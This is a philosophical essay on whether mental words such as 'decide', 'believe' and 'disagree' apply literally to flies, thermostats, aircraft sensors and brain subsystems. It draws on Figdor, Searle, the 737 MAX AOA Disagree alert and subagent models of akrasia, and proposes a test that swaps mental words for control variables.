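Biologists now write in peer-reviewed journals that fruit flies make decisions and that neurons have preferences. In *1. The Problem*, a post about her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that we should take these claims literally. She holds that "decide" refers to the same thing in people and in flies, and that science is discovering what that thing is, much as chemistry discovered what water is.

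This is a claim about what the words refer to. Figdor, in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, allows that many of the biologists' sentences may be false, so she isn't committed to saying that any thermostat has a belief. She limits her view to living things only because of the present evidence, and expects that advances in AI may change this. She also thinks that what is true of objects needn't be true of activities. A flower isn't made of little flowers, but a thing that rotates can have parts that rotate, so no general rule prevents a part from doing what the whole does. Believing might still be more like flying, which a bird's parts can't do by themselves.

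The most serious rival to Figdor's view is what she calls the Technical view. On this view, "decide" means something different for a fly, either a mere pattern of behaviour or a weakened version of what people do. This is close to the minimal reading of the thermostats. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor replies that the Technical view treats the human version as the standard without giving a reason. Nobody thinks that a mantis shrimp has an inferior form of human vision. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a commentary on her book, argues against her that most such uses only extend older and possibly behaviourist senses of the words.

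Her main evidence comes from mathematical models such as the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices between two options. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which drifts until it reaches one of two thresholds. When the options are hard to tell apart, the total drifts more slowly, so people take longer and make more mistakes. *Why I am not a Literalist* (Drayson, 2020) describes how researchers trained fruit flies to choose the stronger of two smells and found the pattern the model predicts.

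An engineer could make a thermostat fit the model too. Suppose it adds its error to a running total every minute and turns on the heating when the total reaches 10. The heating comes on after 5 minutes if the room is 2 degrees too cold, and after 20 minutes if it is half a degree too cold. With a second threshold for cooling and a noisy sensor, the thermostat would also make more mistakes when the error was small.

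Few people would conclude that the engineer had taught the thermostat to make decisions, and Drayson explains why they needn't. Equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of traffic, but traffic isn't a liquid. Figdor herself accepts that if a body of water fitted the drift-diffusion model, we could have good scientific reasons to deny that it decided anything. Drayson thinks we have such reasons to deny that flies decide, because flies don't fit other models of human decisions, such as those in which people retrieve options from memory and choose a strategy. The thermostat doesn't fit those models either.

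### Searle's stomach

Searle rejects the claim that, although he understands no Chinese, some subsystem in him does. He thinks the only grounds for this claim are that the subsystem has the right input and output with a program in between. But his stomach also takes in food and puts out something else, and we can describe what happens in between as a program. By the same reasoning, his stomach would understand too, and so would his heart and liver.

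Searle answers the possible objection that a stomach takes in food, not information, by saying that the Chinese symbols are not information to him either. They are information only to the people outside who interpret them, and those people could also interpret the food in his stomach as information.

This is a good argument against anyone who relies on such slight grounds, including anyone who claims that a feedback loop is enough for a belief or a desire. A stomach contains feedback loops (it makes less acid when its contents become acidic enough, for example), so they would have to accept that it has beliefs or desires. The argument is much weaker against Dennett or Figdor. Dennett can say that we predict a stomach perfectly well without treating it as rational, and Figdor can wait for evidence that a stomach fits some psychological model.

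### AOA DISAGREE

One warning in the cockpit of a Boeing 737 MAX reads "AOA DISAGREE". AOA stands for angle of attack, which Boeing's *737 MAX Software Updates* defines as the difference between the pitch of the plane's nose and the angle of the oncoming wind. The plane has a sensor on the left and another on the right. If L and R are their readings, the condition for the warning has the form

|L − R| > d, for longer than t seconds

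where the engineers choose d and t. This is the ordinary sense in which two clocks or two copies of a bill disagree. It is literally true of the sensors, and it isn't a mental description at all, so we don't need any of the four readings to make sense of it. Nor does it take a feedback loop. Comparing L with R doesn't change either of them.

The warning can still matter a great deal. Fear of Landing's *Lion Air flight 610 and the AOA Disagree alert* reports that a newly fitted sensor on that plane was misaligned by about 21 degrees, a key factor in its crash. The alert should have revealed this immediately. But Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn't Work* (2019) reports that, because of an error, the alert worked only on planes with an optional indicator, which only about a fifth of buyers had chosen, and that it did not work on Lion Air's plane.

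Satcom Guru (2019), a specialist blog, points out that when two sensors disagree in this sense, we can't tell which is right. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right either, since L − R would be zero if both were wrong by 21 degrees in the same direction. But if they differ by 21 degrees, at least one is wrong, because designers put both there to measure the same angle. Two thermostats on different floors may not disagree even in this sense, because if one reads 23 °C upstairs and the other reads 17 °C downstairs, both may be correct.

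### Being of two minds

People often describe inner conflicts as arguments between parts of themselves. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* explains akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, as "subagent disagreement about what to do". Its example is someone who looks at his phone whenever he is bored, although he thinks he had better ideas when he let his mind wander. In the post's model of the brain, different systems send competing bids to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. A strong bid suppresses the others until one action wins. According to the post, the habit persists because some subsystems think it should change while others "remain unconvinced".

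But the post also describes the habit, in what it calls a drastic simplification, as a neural pattern that responds to boredom by producing an intention to look at the phone. That is not much more than a thermostat does, and it is hard to see what such a pattern could be unconvinced of. Saying "its bid is still stronger" explains the same behaviour and suggests a remedy, which is to practise doing something else until the new habit's bid is stronger.

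The post's example of Eric is harder to treat this way. As a child, Eric learned that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so he says yes to everything. When this leaves him no time for himself, he starts avoiding anyone who might ask him for a favour. Eventually he becomes exhausted and depressed, which at least gives him an acceptable excuse. The post attributes each of these strategies to a "protector" that is trying to prevent something terrible.

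Describing only the strength of bids leaves out that Eric's fear is about something and may now be out of date. In the therapy described in the post, a person goes back to old memories to check whether the danger is still there. But Eric himself learned that refusing was dangerous, and he can find out that it no longer is. We can say that he is mistaken without adding that a smaller person inside him is mistaken too.

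The same goes for a divided opinion. Suppose Priya can't decide whether to take a job in Oslo, because the work is better but she would miss her father. We might say that one part of her is for it and another is against. But if each part held its own opinion, they would be like two friends who firmly disagree, and neither would be ambivalent. Priya is ambivalent because both considerations are hers and she has to weigh them against each other. If a part could waver too, we would need still smaller parts to explain that, until we reached parts that had no opinions and only influenced her more or less strongly. Conflicting processes in Priya's brain may well explain why she wavers, but they don't need opinions to do it.

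A defender of subagents could say that some of them are much more complex than this, with memories, fears and plans. If so, they might have opinions because of everything else they could do, not merely because they were on one side of a conflict.

### Replacing the mental word

These cases suggest a way to test whether a mental word adds anything to the description of a part. We can replace the word with the control variable, the quantity that the part measures or acts on, and check whether the new sentence predicts and explains as much and still lets us identify what would count as a mistake.

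| With the mental word | With the control variable | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The upstairs thermostat mistakenly believes it is cold | Its sensor, which is there to measure the room, reads 17 °C when the room is at 23 °C | Nothing |
| The upstairs thermostat disagrees with the downstairs one | One calls for heat below 21 °C and the other below 17 °C | Nothing, unless the guest meant Tom and Maria |
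| The habit is unconvinced | Its bid is still stronger | Nothing |
| Ahmed's brain thinks he is too cold | His body is regulating its temperature to 39 °C | Nothing |
| Ahmed thinks the office is too cold | His skin feels cold | That he could be wrong about the office, and would change his mind if he learned of his fever |

Searle uses a similar rule for a robot that behaves like a person. He says we would stop ascribing a mind to it if we could account for its behaviour in some other way. This may rule out too much, since Nozick's Martians could account for even a stockbroker's behaviour by following the particles. The replacement test avoids this result because it allows a mental word to be replaced only by a quantity that the part measures or acts on, and we can't predict what the stockbroker will do next from any such quantity. But the test only shows whether a mental word helps us predict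 behaviour, so it could never detect a thermostat's flash of experience, if it had one.

The system that McCarthy wished for is a harder case. Suppose we replace "it knows that the valve is stuck" with "water is flowing after the command to stop". If the system only sends a message to the plumber, we lose nothing. But suppose it shuts everything down to let the house cool, as the household did. The flow meter now reads zero, but the valve is still stuck and the system ought to keep both floors in step when it starts again, so the flow reading no longer predicts what it will do.

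An engineer could say that the system stores a bit meaning "valve stuck" instead of saying that it "knows" the valve is stuck. But suppose the system can also work out for itself that the guest room will be too hot tonight, and offer the guest another bed. As with the controller that switched on the oven, she could not predict that from any list of rules for the bit. She would have to ask what follows from the valve being stuck, as she would to predict what the plumber will do.
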